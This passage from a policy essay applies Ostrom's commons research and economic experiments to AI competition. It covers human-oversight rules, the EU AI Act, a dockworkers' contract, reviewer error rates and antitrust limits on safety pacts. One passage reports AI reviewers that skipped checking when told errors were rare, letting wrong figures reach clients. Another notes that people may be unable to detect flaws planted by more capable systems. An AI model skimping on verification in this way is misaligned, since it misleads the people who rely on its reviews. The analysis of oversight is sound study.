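Ostrom expected successful communities to share particular rules. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and recorded the rules in the most detailed ones. They found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how much, when and where each user could take from it. No particular rule distinguished the successes from the failures, so she looked for more general features and arrived at eight "design principles".

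| Design principle | How Valencia's farmers meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The farmers on eight named canals share the water |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | Shares rise and fall with the river, and farmers contribute to the upkeep |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Farmers elect the boards that run their canals |
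| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Each canal has its own guard |
| Penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders | The ordinances set a penalty for each kind of offense |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The tribunal can sit every Thursday, without lawyers |
| Governments let the users make their own rules | The king granted this right in 1250 |
| Several layers of organization, if the system is large | Each canal runs itself, the syndics coordinate the eight, and a state water commissioner is above them |

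The penalties were milder than game theorists had often assumed. Ostrom's team found no community that used a grim trigger, which means ending cooperation for good after a single violation. A small first fine shows everyone that somebody noticed the cheating, without treating a weak moment as a major crime. An AI agreement that ended as soon as one company broke it would be a grim trigger, and nothing in these cases suggests that it would last.

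Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that tested the principles. According to Ostrom, two-thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems meet most of the principles and that failed ones do not. The reviewers also made some of the wording more precise, for example by separating the boundaries of the resource from those of the group.

This is good support, but it leaves the direction of causation uncertain. Neighbors who already trust one another can manage with small fines and cheap hearings, so the principles may partly result from cooperation. Scholars can also find a commons that lasted 500 years more easily than one that collapsed after five, so failures may be underrepresented.

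Comparisons within one country are more convincing. Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and some by the national government. The farmers had often built their dams from mud, trees and stones, while many of the government systems had better engineering, paid for by foreign aid. Yet after Lam allowed for differences in terrain and size, the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced bigger harvests. The systems were not randomly assigned to farmers or the government, so some unmeasured difference could still explain part of the gap.

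An earlier comparison of irrigation systems in several countries is less clear. Of 25 systems run by farmers, 18 (72%) performed well. Ostrom reported that 40% of government systems did, but she also counted 7 successes out of 12, which is 58%. With so few systems, the difference between 72% and 58% could easily be chance.

Studies of forests give reason not to rely on a law's wording alone. Tanya Hayes compared 76 legally protected forests with 87 others and found no significant difference in tree density. By contrast, a study of 178 groups of forest users found a strong relationship between tree density and how much the users monitored the forest. A law that requires a human reviewer for every AI decision could similarly have little effect if nobody checks what the reviewer does.

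### Talk, fines, and both

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from the character of the people who adopted it, which is hard to do in field studies, but the stakes are smaller. The title *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) is a reply to Hobbes's remark about covenants.

In every round, eight students each received tokens and divided them between two markets. A token in the safe market always paid 5 cents. A token in the shared market paid 23 − X/4 cents, where X was the total number of tokens all eight put there. Each token therefore paid less as the group put more into the shared market, just as each cow gets less grass when more cows graze a pasture.

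The group earns the most when X is 36. Each token in the shared market then pays 14 cents, 9 more than in the safe one, so the group earns an extra 36 × 9 = 324 cents. If each student puts in an average of 4.5 tokens, each earns an extra 40.5 cents. If one of them then adds 10 more tokens, the shared market pays 11.5 cents a token. The cheater's extra earnings rise to about 94 cents, while those of each other student fall to about 29 cents.

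If each student simply does what is best for himself, theory predicts that each will put in 8 tokens. X is then 64, the shared market pays only 7 cents per token, and the group earns an extra 128 cents, about 40% of the possible maximum. Students who could not communicate earned even less, because together they put in more than 64 tokens.

The experimenters then let some groups talk face to face between rounds. The students still made their choices in private and learned only the group's total afterwards, so anyone could break a promise without being identified. Talking increased earnings substantially, although in theory it should have made no difference. Most students kept their promises much of the time, and when the total came out too high, the group scolded the culprit without knowing who it was.

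Other groups could not talk, but any student could pay a fee to fine another. Students did this often. Overuse fell, but the fees and fines cost more than the group had gained. A few students seem to have taken revenge by fining people who had limited their own use.

Among groups that could discuss the problem and decide for themselves whether to have fines, those that chose fines earned 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines. This was more than under any other arrangement. It gives some support to Hardin's phrase, since these students had agreed to coerce one another. But the groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

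People may not want penalties at first. In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), 84 people played 30 rounds and chose before each round whether to join a group that allowed punishment or one that didn't. Only about a third began in the group with punishment. By the end, nearly everyone was in that group and contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

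A company that opposes a rule today might likewise change its mind after seeing how one works elsewhere. But in the experiment, only members of a group shared in what it produced, so someone who stayed out of the punishing group lost the benefit of its cooperation. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement can still benefit from it without accepting its limits.

The most serious contrary evidence comes from Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008), who ran the same experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities. People in groups of four could contribute to a shared fund, then punish one another by paying to reduce each other's earnings. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, people mostly punished those who contributed little. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had. With punishment available,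 people in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while people in Athens contributed fewer than 6.

Such punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. Some of it was probably revenge, and some may have been resentment of people who made the others look bad. AI companies have similar reasons to dislike a careful rival, especially one that publishes its own failures and so raises questions about theirs. If the companies could fine one another directly, they might punish the most candid one. An independent judge is safer, and Valencia's farmers also follow this principle by having judges from the opposite bank.

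### Chosen rules and imposed rules

Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tested an outside rule in ten Colombian villages whose people depended on local forests. The villagers played a game in which they decided how much time to spend gathering wood. In five villages, they could talk after the first ten rounds. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit and a penalty, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round. Villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked.

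Ostrom took this as a sign that outside rules can "crowd out" people's willingness to cooperate. A villager may start thinking about his chances of getting caught instead of what he owes his neighbors. But the experiment compared good conversation with weak enforcement, and an inspector who came every other round might have produced a different result. The experiment is better evidence against announcing a rule and hardly enforcing it than against outside rules in general.

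Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) tested whether voting itself makes a difference. Students in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperative partner. The fine turned the dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. After the vote, a computer randomly either applied the result or made the choice itself.

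Some groups had a fine because they had voted for it, and others had the same fine because a computer had imposed it. The groups that had voted for it cooperated more, even when the researchers compared only students who had voted the same way, so the difference was not just due to cooperative people voting for fines. A likely reason is that students in groups that voted for the fine learned that most of the others wanted to cooperate, which is what people in an assurance problem need to know.

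Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) tested a similar idea by varying how the enforcer was chosen. In a game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives, some groups elected a monitor who could penalize members for contributing little, while others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and most when they had elected the monitor, although elected and randomly chosen monitors had the same powers. The way an enforcer is appointed therefore matters for cooperation as well as for legitimacy.

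Cooperation in games played for small sums can reflect how people behave in real life. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt studied people who fished on a lake in northeastern Brazil and found that those who contributed more in such a game also used nets with wider holes, which let young fish escape. This is encouraging, but a fisherman chooses his own net, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors, who can replace a cooperative chief executive with a more aggressive one.

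These findings suggest that AI companies will follow a rule more willingly if they help write it, but the theory of regulatory capture suggests that they will write it for their own benefit. Valencia avoids this conflict because the farmers who make the rules also run short of water if the rules are bad. A board of only AI developers would leave out the public, so it would not meet Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules can help change them.

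### How far an AI race resembles a commons

The evidence applies better to some AI races than to others. The handful of frontier developers and the thousands of companies that use their products are each unlike Valencia's farmers, but in different ways.

| Condition | Valencia's farmers | Frontier developers | Companies that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Many, but organized by canal | A handful | Many thousands |
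| Boundaries | Anyone who irrigates from the canals | Current leaders are obvious, future ones are not | Almost any company could join |
| Visible conduct | A guard can see an open gate | Rivals can't see most research | Outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer really reads anything |
| Repeated dealings | For generations | For years, unless one expects to win outright | Regular within an industry, rare outside it |
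| Speed of change | Old ordinances still work | A new model may arrive within months | Slower, because companies take time to reorganize |
| Reversibility | Mostly, by the next harvest | Perhaps not, after a catastrophe | Usually, if the company keeps people who know the work |

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage, though perhaps a modest one. The Nepalese irrigation systems Lam studied had as many as 475 irrigators, and he found no significant relationship between the number of irrigators and how well a system performed. Arun Agrawal found that moderately sized groups managed forests better than small ones, which struggled to keep enough people on watch. Thousands of companies could copy Valencia by forming industry groups under a national body.

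The hospitals in a single city are probably the closest match to a lasting commons. If they all use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, they might agree that a nurse must approve each decision. The hospitals are few, they will deal with one another for decades, and each could send a nurse to observe the others for a day. If approval takes too long, they can change the rule the next month.

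Frontier developers have much more trouble seeing what their rivals do than the students in the 1992 experiment did. The students didn't know who had cheated, but they learned the group's total after every round, so they knew when somebody had. Nobody publishes a comparable total for AI research. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* complained that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately.

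Speed is an even greater difficulty. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern concluded in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions can sustain resources for centuries but "often fail when rapid change occurs". Ostrom also noticed that users rarely organize until they can see the resource running short, and by then a sudden change may leave them too little time. Valencia's farmers have had centuries to correct their mistakes, but a rule that an AI company spends a year negotiating may apply to models nobody uses any more.

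Light penalties for a first offense also make sense only when that offense does limited harm. A farmer who steals water for the first time may ruin a neighbor's beans, but the canal survives, so the community can fine him lightly and see whether he does it again. Relying on a light fine would be reckless if the first offense could be a training run that produces an uncontrollable AI system. Developers could still use mild penalties for late reports or incomplete records, but they would need a way to stop the most dangerous violations in advance.

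People who use a lasting commons usually depend on it and expect to keep depending on it. Ostrom contrasted local fishermen with industrial fleets that can empty one fishery and move to another. An AI developer that expects to win the race soon may care as little about future cooperation as those fleets do, even though it can't leave the world it has changed.

A group can keep its own rules more easily if outside authorities accept them, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed President Trump's opposition, competition and profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. An agreement to slow down could also break competition law, which generally treats rivals who agree to produce less as a cartel.

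Ostrom thought the pessimistic theory about self-government was likely to be right when people can't communicate and have no way to build trust, and she named ocean fisheries and the stratosphere as the closest examples. A worldwide race to automate AI research is similar in scale. But the heads of the leading American companies can talk whenever they like, and several of them met at the White House in September 2026.

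The accord they signed there still lacks some features of a lasting commons. Its boundaries are incomplete because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The same article reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted the accord. It also had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu.

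The six companies have since added deadlines. Each promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The experiments suggest that such promises can have some effect, because students kept many of theirs with no penalty for breaking them. Ostrom also thought that groups with little trust could build more by starting with small changes that most members follow. But the students met repeatedly and learned after each round whether the group had kept its promises. The companies could come closer to those conditions by publishing the auditors' findings on a fixed date and meeting to discuss them.

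The six AI companies could also change who employs the auditors. A canal guard in Valencia works for all the farmers on the canal, but each AI company will hire its own auditor and can presumably replace one who finds too much. If the companies paid into a common fund and an independent board assigned the auditors, no company could choose a lenient one. That would cost them very little, so a refusal would be a bad sign.

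## What a rule on human oversight would require

A workable rule has to name something that outside auditors can observe, whoever employs them, and that a company can't easily fake. If a company promises only to keep people in control of its AI, an auditor could find people at their desks and report that the company has kept its promise, even if those people control very little.

### Five kinds of rule

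Lawmakers could require a person to approve certain decisions, ban workplaces that run without people, tax automation, make developers wait before using a stronger model to help build the next one, or guarantee that somebody can stop a system.

| Rule | What an inspector would measure | Who bears the cost | Which race it slows | How a company could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves specified decisions | Approvals, and the time and information behind them | The company, and customers who pay more or wait longer | Removing people from decisions | An employee approves everything |
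| No fully automated workplace | People per shift or per machine | The employer and its customers | Replacing workers | One person stays on with nothing to do |
| A tax on automation | Workers replaced, or machines and software in use | Companies that automate, and their customers | Replacing workers | A new subsidiary does the work and never hires anyone to replace |
| A required wait | Days between finishing a model and using it to develop the next | Frontier developers, and people who would benefit from the next model | Automating AI research | Many small upgrades, each too minor to trigger the wait |
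| A guaranteed power to stop a system | Minutes from order to shutdown in a drill | The company, which must keep a substitute ready | Removing people from decisions or from AI research | A stop button that nobody can afford to press |

A tax lets a company keep automating if it pays, which can be an advantage. In the ten-firm trap, a firm that drops human review costs every firm 1, including itself, and a tax of 9 makes it take into account the losses to the other nine. A firm that gains 3 by dropping review would end up at 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, so it keeps its reviewers. A firm with better software that gains 15 would end up at 15 − 1 − 9 = 5 and drop its reviewers, a gain that a ban would prevent. Its tax payment would be just enough to compensate the other nine firms for losing 1 each, so nobody would be worse off.

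A tax works only if somebody can estimate the damage and money can make up for it, which is plausible for lost wages but not for a catastrophe. Deciding what to tax is also hard. A tax on replacing workers would apply to a bank that lays off 200 clerks because it has automated their work, but not to a new bank that never employed any clerks.

A required wait slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every nine months, and a law makes it wait three months before using each one to develop the next. If the developer can't make much progress during the wait, the cycle takes twelve months, and progress is 25% slower. If automated research had already cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to four, and progress would be 75% slower. But somebody has to decide how much stronger a model must be to count as new, and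 a developer that improves its models every week could try to stay below that threshold.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to guaranteeing a power to stop a system. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking), interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The paper notes that the article requires somebody to be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present.

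The article requires human approval in just one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. A software company can still build an excellent override button and sell it to a bank whose staff have no time to decide whether to use it. Neither article specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case or what share of the errors they should catch.

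The high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts, along with AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. It doesn't include the use of AI to develop better AI, so Article 14 would do little to slow the race to automate that work.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, most will now start on December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products on August 2, 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the provisions the European Commission proposed to postpone in November 2025. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states approved the amendments in June 2026, and the amendments were in force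 by the end of July.

Technical standards weren't ready, which was one reason for the delay. But the Future of Privacy Forum also links the amendments to the Commission's wider push to make Europe more competitive. A rule that binds every company selling in Europe protects careful companies from careless rivals only in that market. European companies still face such rivals elsewhere, and legislators evidently felt some of that pressure too.

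The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to do their best to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to support those employees in learning about it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a union of American dockworkers, signed a contract in March 2025 with USMX, an alliance of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. Until September 30, 2030, the contract forbids employers at ports from Maine to Texas to develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction".

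A person could satisfy that definition by pressing one button in the morning, so the contract adds more specific terms. It bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. Employers may run newly installed cranes in the storage yard remotely, but an operator must control the horizontal and vertical movement of the cargo. A terminal must also have at least one operator per crane whenever it serves ships and trucks at the same time, which an inspector can verify by counting people and cranes.

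An employer that wants other new technology has to notify the union before buying it. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee fails too, the matter must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to decide. The whole process can take 210 days plus the hearing. The two sides can agree to skip it for minor technology that doesn't affect jobs.

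The union can request an audit of any technology that has gone through this process. The union and the employers' alliance choose the auditor together, so a terminal can't pick a lenient one. A terminal that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day, which is about the basic wages for 23 eight-hour shifts at the current top rate of $54 an hour. A large terminal could save more than that by automating, but if it refuses to admit a violation, the union may also stop working there.

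The same threat keeps competing employers in the agreement. The contract binds every member of the alliance and every company that subscribes later. The union may refuse to unload the ships of any line that hasn't subscribed or to work for other employers that stay out. A free rider would gain little from its rivals' restraint if it had nobody to move its containers. Since all the terminals on these coasts accept the same limits, none loses business to a neighbor by keeping its crane operators.

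The employers still don't seem to have wanted the ban for its own sake. According to Fortune (2025), the agreement came only after a three-day strike, and port operators and shipping companies argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The contract looks more like a trade than an escape from a race to automate that the employers regretted. They gave up full automation and agreed to raise top wages from $39 to $63 an hour over six years in return for labor peace and a way to introduce some technology.

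The union compromised too. It had earlier rejected even partial automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The ILA (2025) reported that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract.

Critics complain mainly that the contract makes ports less efficient, partly because employers have to hire workers when they introduce new technology. Importers and exporters, who had no vote on the contract, pay for any inefficiency. The employers' comparison with foreign ports doesn't show how large this cost is, because those ports may differ in many ways besides their cranes. The ban also applies only within the union's territory. Several West Coast terminals are already fully or almost fully automated, according to Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance*, so some cargo could go there instead.

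The contract is well designed for protecting jobs but is a poorer model for overseeing AI decisions, because counting the people in a room doesn't show whether they are paying attention.

### Twenty-nine seconds

The Uber test car that killed pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted the operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. A car going 40 miles an hour travels less than 12 feet in that time. The operator was present and had the authority to brake, but the alert came too late for her to do anything useful.

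Office work can create the same problem less visibly. Suppose a lender's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and the law requires a person to approve each decision. If the lender gives this job to one employee, she has 28.8 seconds for each application in an eight-hour day without breaks. She can read the AI's recommendation and a short explanation in that time, but she cannot find out whether the system has confused the applicant with someone of the same name.

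If she earns $400 a day, this kind of review costs the lender 40 cents per application. If a proper check takes six minutes, she could do only 80 a day, and the lender would need 12.5 reviewers for 1,000 applications, at a cost of $5 per application. The difference is $4,600 a day, or $1.15 million over 250 working days. A law that requires only approval lets the lender keep that money, so lenders could still compete by hurrying their reviewers even though they could no longer drop them.

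Governments have often required human involvement without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Some restricted only decisions made solely by machines, so adding a token human could be enough to avoid the restriction. Others required that people be free to overrule the algorithm. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the word.

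Most of the evidence Green reviewed suggested that people were bad at all these tasks. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges readily overruled algorithms, but often to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Green also warned that oversight rules can make officials feel safe using a faulty system, and then leave a junior employee to take the blame for its mistakes.

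### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Those studies mostly involved simpler algorithms than today's AI, but reviewers have done little better in recent experiments. In one from 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, including four replies with errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Epocrates reported that between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies went out unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

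Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers planted. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

These rates would be a problem for the lender even if its hurried reviewer could match them. If the AI is wrong about 2% of the 1,000 applications, she catches about 9 of the 20 errors and misses 11. She also objects to 98 of the 980 correct decisions. If each objection takes ten minutes to investigate, the 107 objections take almost 18 hours of work a day. Her manager will probably tell her to object less often, and she will then miss more errors.

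Reviewers can also fail to notice unfairness. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people who had no AI or a neutral AI chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI moderately favored either group, participants did too, and when it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less so. The highest figure appears in the title of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

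Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission ran a similar experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, whether the AI was fair or biased. A reviewer can therefore appear independent, overruling an AI system almost half the time, without being any more likely to overrule it when it is unfair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that using the fair system did reduce gender bias, so improving the AI may sometimes help more than adding an overseer.

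Still, human review can work well. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, they can lose by default, and court staff may have to check whether the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that directed reviewers to the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, and they needed over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement about the balance of the debt. An assistant probably helps people more by showing them where to look than by just giving them an answer.

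Reviewers also do well when they can compare the AI's work with something reliable. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking such a note can often go back to a recording or remember what the patient said. But in simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that pace, a clinician could edit about 107 notes in an eight-hour day.

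### What the rule would have to fix

A law on loan decisions would therefore need to limit reviewers' workload. Regulators could time careful reviewers on a sample of real applications and use the results to limit how many each person may handle in a day. A minimum time per application would be easier to check but easier to fake, since an employee can leave an application open while she does something else.

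A lender that can't afford 12 or 13 reviewers could have one person check 80 of the 1,000 applications properly. The lender could choose some of the 80 at random to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and the rest from refusals that would do the applicant particular harm. The other 920 applicants would go without human review, but no applicant gets a real review when one person spends 28.8 seconds on each of the 1,000.

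Reviewers also need a chance to think for themselves. They could judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, and inspectors could audit cases where the reviewer and the AI agree as well as those where they don't. Judging every case before seeing the answer would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a lender might require it for one application in ten.

Competence is necessary, but experience and training don't guarantee it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose AI advice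 contained planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those whose advice had none. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence of competence.

The reviewer must be able to overrule the AI without needing permission from a manager whose targets depend on speed. A law could forbid lenders to base her pay on how many cases she finishes or how often she agrees with the system. It shouldn't require her to disagree a certain percentage of the time, though some official guidelines have treated frequent agreement as a sign that no human is really deciding. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a reviewer required to overrule 10% of its decisions would overturn at least 80 correct ones for every 1,000 she reviews.

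Regulators can measure the reviewer's judgment more directly by having the lender plant errors. Airports already test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The lender would mix fictitious applications with real ones, attach a wrong AI decision to some of the fictitious ones, and record which errors the reviewer caught. It would also have to count how often she rejected correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch every error.

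Suppose the law requires reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors. A reviewer who normally catches 44% of them has about a 12% chance of passing a test with five errors by luck, but practically no chance of passing one with 50. A reviewer who handles 80 applications a day sees about 1,600 in a month, so 50 planted errors would make up about 3% of her work.

The results also depend on who chooses the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers that checked business briefs for wrong figures. They caught one kind of error 89% of the time, because it left a visible duplicate in the text, but caught other kinds only 44% to 67%. A lender that designed its own test would be tempted to use the easy kind, so an outside body should choose the errors and base them on mistakes the AI has made.

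Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In the same study, the drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When the researchers told the AI reviewers that the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no checking, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewers had the true rate, they always checked something, and no wrong figures reached the client. People may react differently, but they seem unlikely to check harder after hearing that the system is almost never wrong.

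A power to stop the AI needs testing too. If the lender has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan, switching off the system means closing the business, and no employee will dare to do it. The lender could turn off the AI for one day every three months and have people make the most urgent decisions. That would test whether the stop button worked and whether the staff could manage without the system, and it would keep them in practice.

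All this is possible because people can find out whether a loan decision was wrong. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends partly on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the overseer has the means to intervene. In automated AI research, errors may not be detectable. A researcher who reviews an experiment designed by a more capable system may have no reliable way to recognize a subtle flaw, and regulators can plant only the kinds of error they already know about.

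Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard in a frontier laboratory than in a bank, however much time the reviewer has. A required wait and a power to stop depend less on the reviewer understanding each decision, because an inspector can check, just by measuring time, that a developer waited 90 days and that it can halt a training run in ten minutes. But the wait is useful only if people spend it testing the model, and somebody still has to recognize when to order a stop.

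## Enforcing the rule within one country

A developer that waits 90 days before using a new model to build the next one may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Developers could all promise one another to wait, but that promise might be illegal in the United States and the European Union.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges allow reasonable ones, because almost every contract restrains somebody. The seller of a bakery, for instance, may promise the buyer not to open another one nearby. To decide whether an agreement is reasonable, judges consider only whether it helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the industry in question.

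The Supreme Court applied this principle to safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to tell a client their price until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the trial court ruled against the society without finding out whether this was true. The Supreme Court agreed that it didn't matter, and called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

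The Court conceded that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law. Only Congress could make such an exception.

An engineer could still refuse on his own to discuss prices, and an AI developer is likewise free to pause on its own. But in a trap, pausing alone leaves the developer worse off, and competition law may forbid the agreement to pause together that would help.

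The engineers' case probably doesn't rule out every safety agreement. Companies that run the same outside tests, or warn one another about dangerous flaws, can still compete on price and quality. An agreement to release models later is legally riskier because, whatever the motive, it looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less.

A case about car exhaust shows where the line between legal and illegal cooperation might fall. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together, but the department accused them of cooperating to delay the controls, starting as early as 1953.

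The carmakers never admitted to a conspiracy. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. Several states and cities wanted the settlement to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for triple damages, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms. So the case doesn't establish that there was a conspiracy, and it is a weak precedent.

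The settlement barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about pollution controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later relaxed these terms to expressly allow joint research, but still forbade agreements to delay installing the controls. By the same logic, AI companies could probably run a safety laboratory together, but agreeing on release dates would be risky.

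The carmakers' experience also suggests that a government's encouragement offers little protection. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers audits and internal controls, so it doesn't obviously limit what they sell. If they added a promise to slow down, the president's approval would not by itself make that promise legal.

European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement.

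The article exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves enough competition. A safety agreement might qualify, but the companies have to judge this for themselves, and a mistake can cost each up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Making cooperation legal

Congress could exempt a particular kind of agreement from the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can also tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan they have described, though a customer could still sue. The 1982 judgment gave the carmakers a similar option by allowing any agreement the department had approved in writing.

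The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives companies a defense against antitrust lawsuits if they cooperate under an agreement the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020 the government used it to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration that regarded AI as a threat to national security might try the same approach, although the law was not written to slow an industry down.

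Any such permission should be public. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to let their settlement lapse without publishing the explanation the law required or inviting comments. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and the judge canceled the arrangement. Secrecy would be at least as dangerous with AI companies, which could use meetings about a slowdown to discuss prices.

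A legislature could more simply order every developer to wait. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another, and they may lobby for the law together. The order also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement. But somebody has to decide how large the penalty for breaking it should be.

### How big a fine has to be

In the ten-firm trap, a firm that drops human review while the other nine keep theirs gains $2 million a year. A fine deters the firm only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds that gain. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine must exceed $10 million, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed $40 million. The economist Gary Becker worked out the general theory in 1968.

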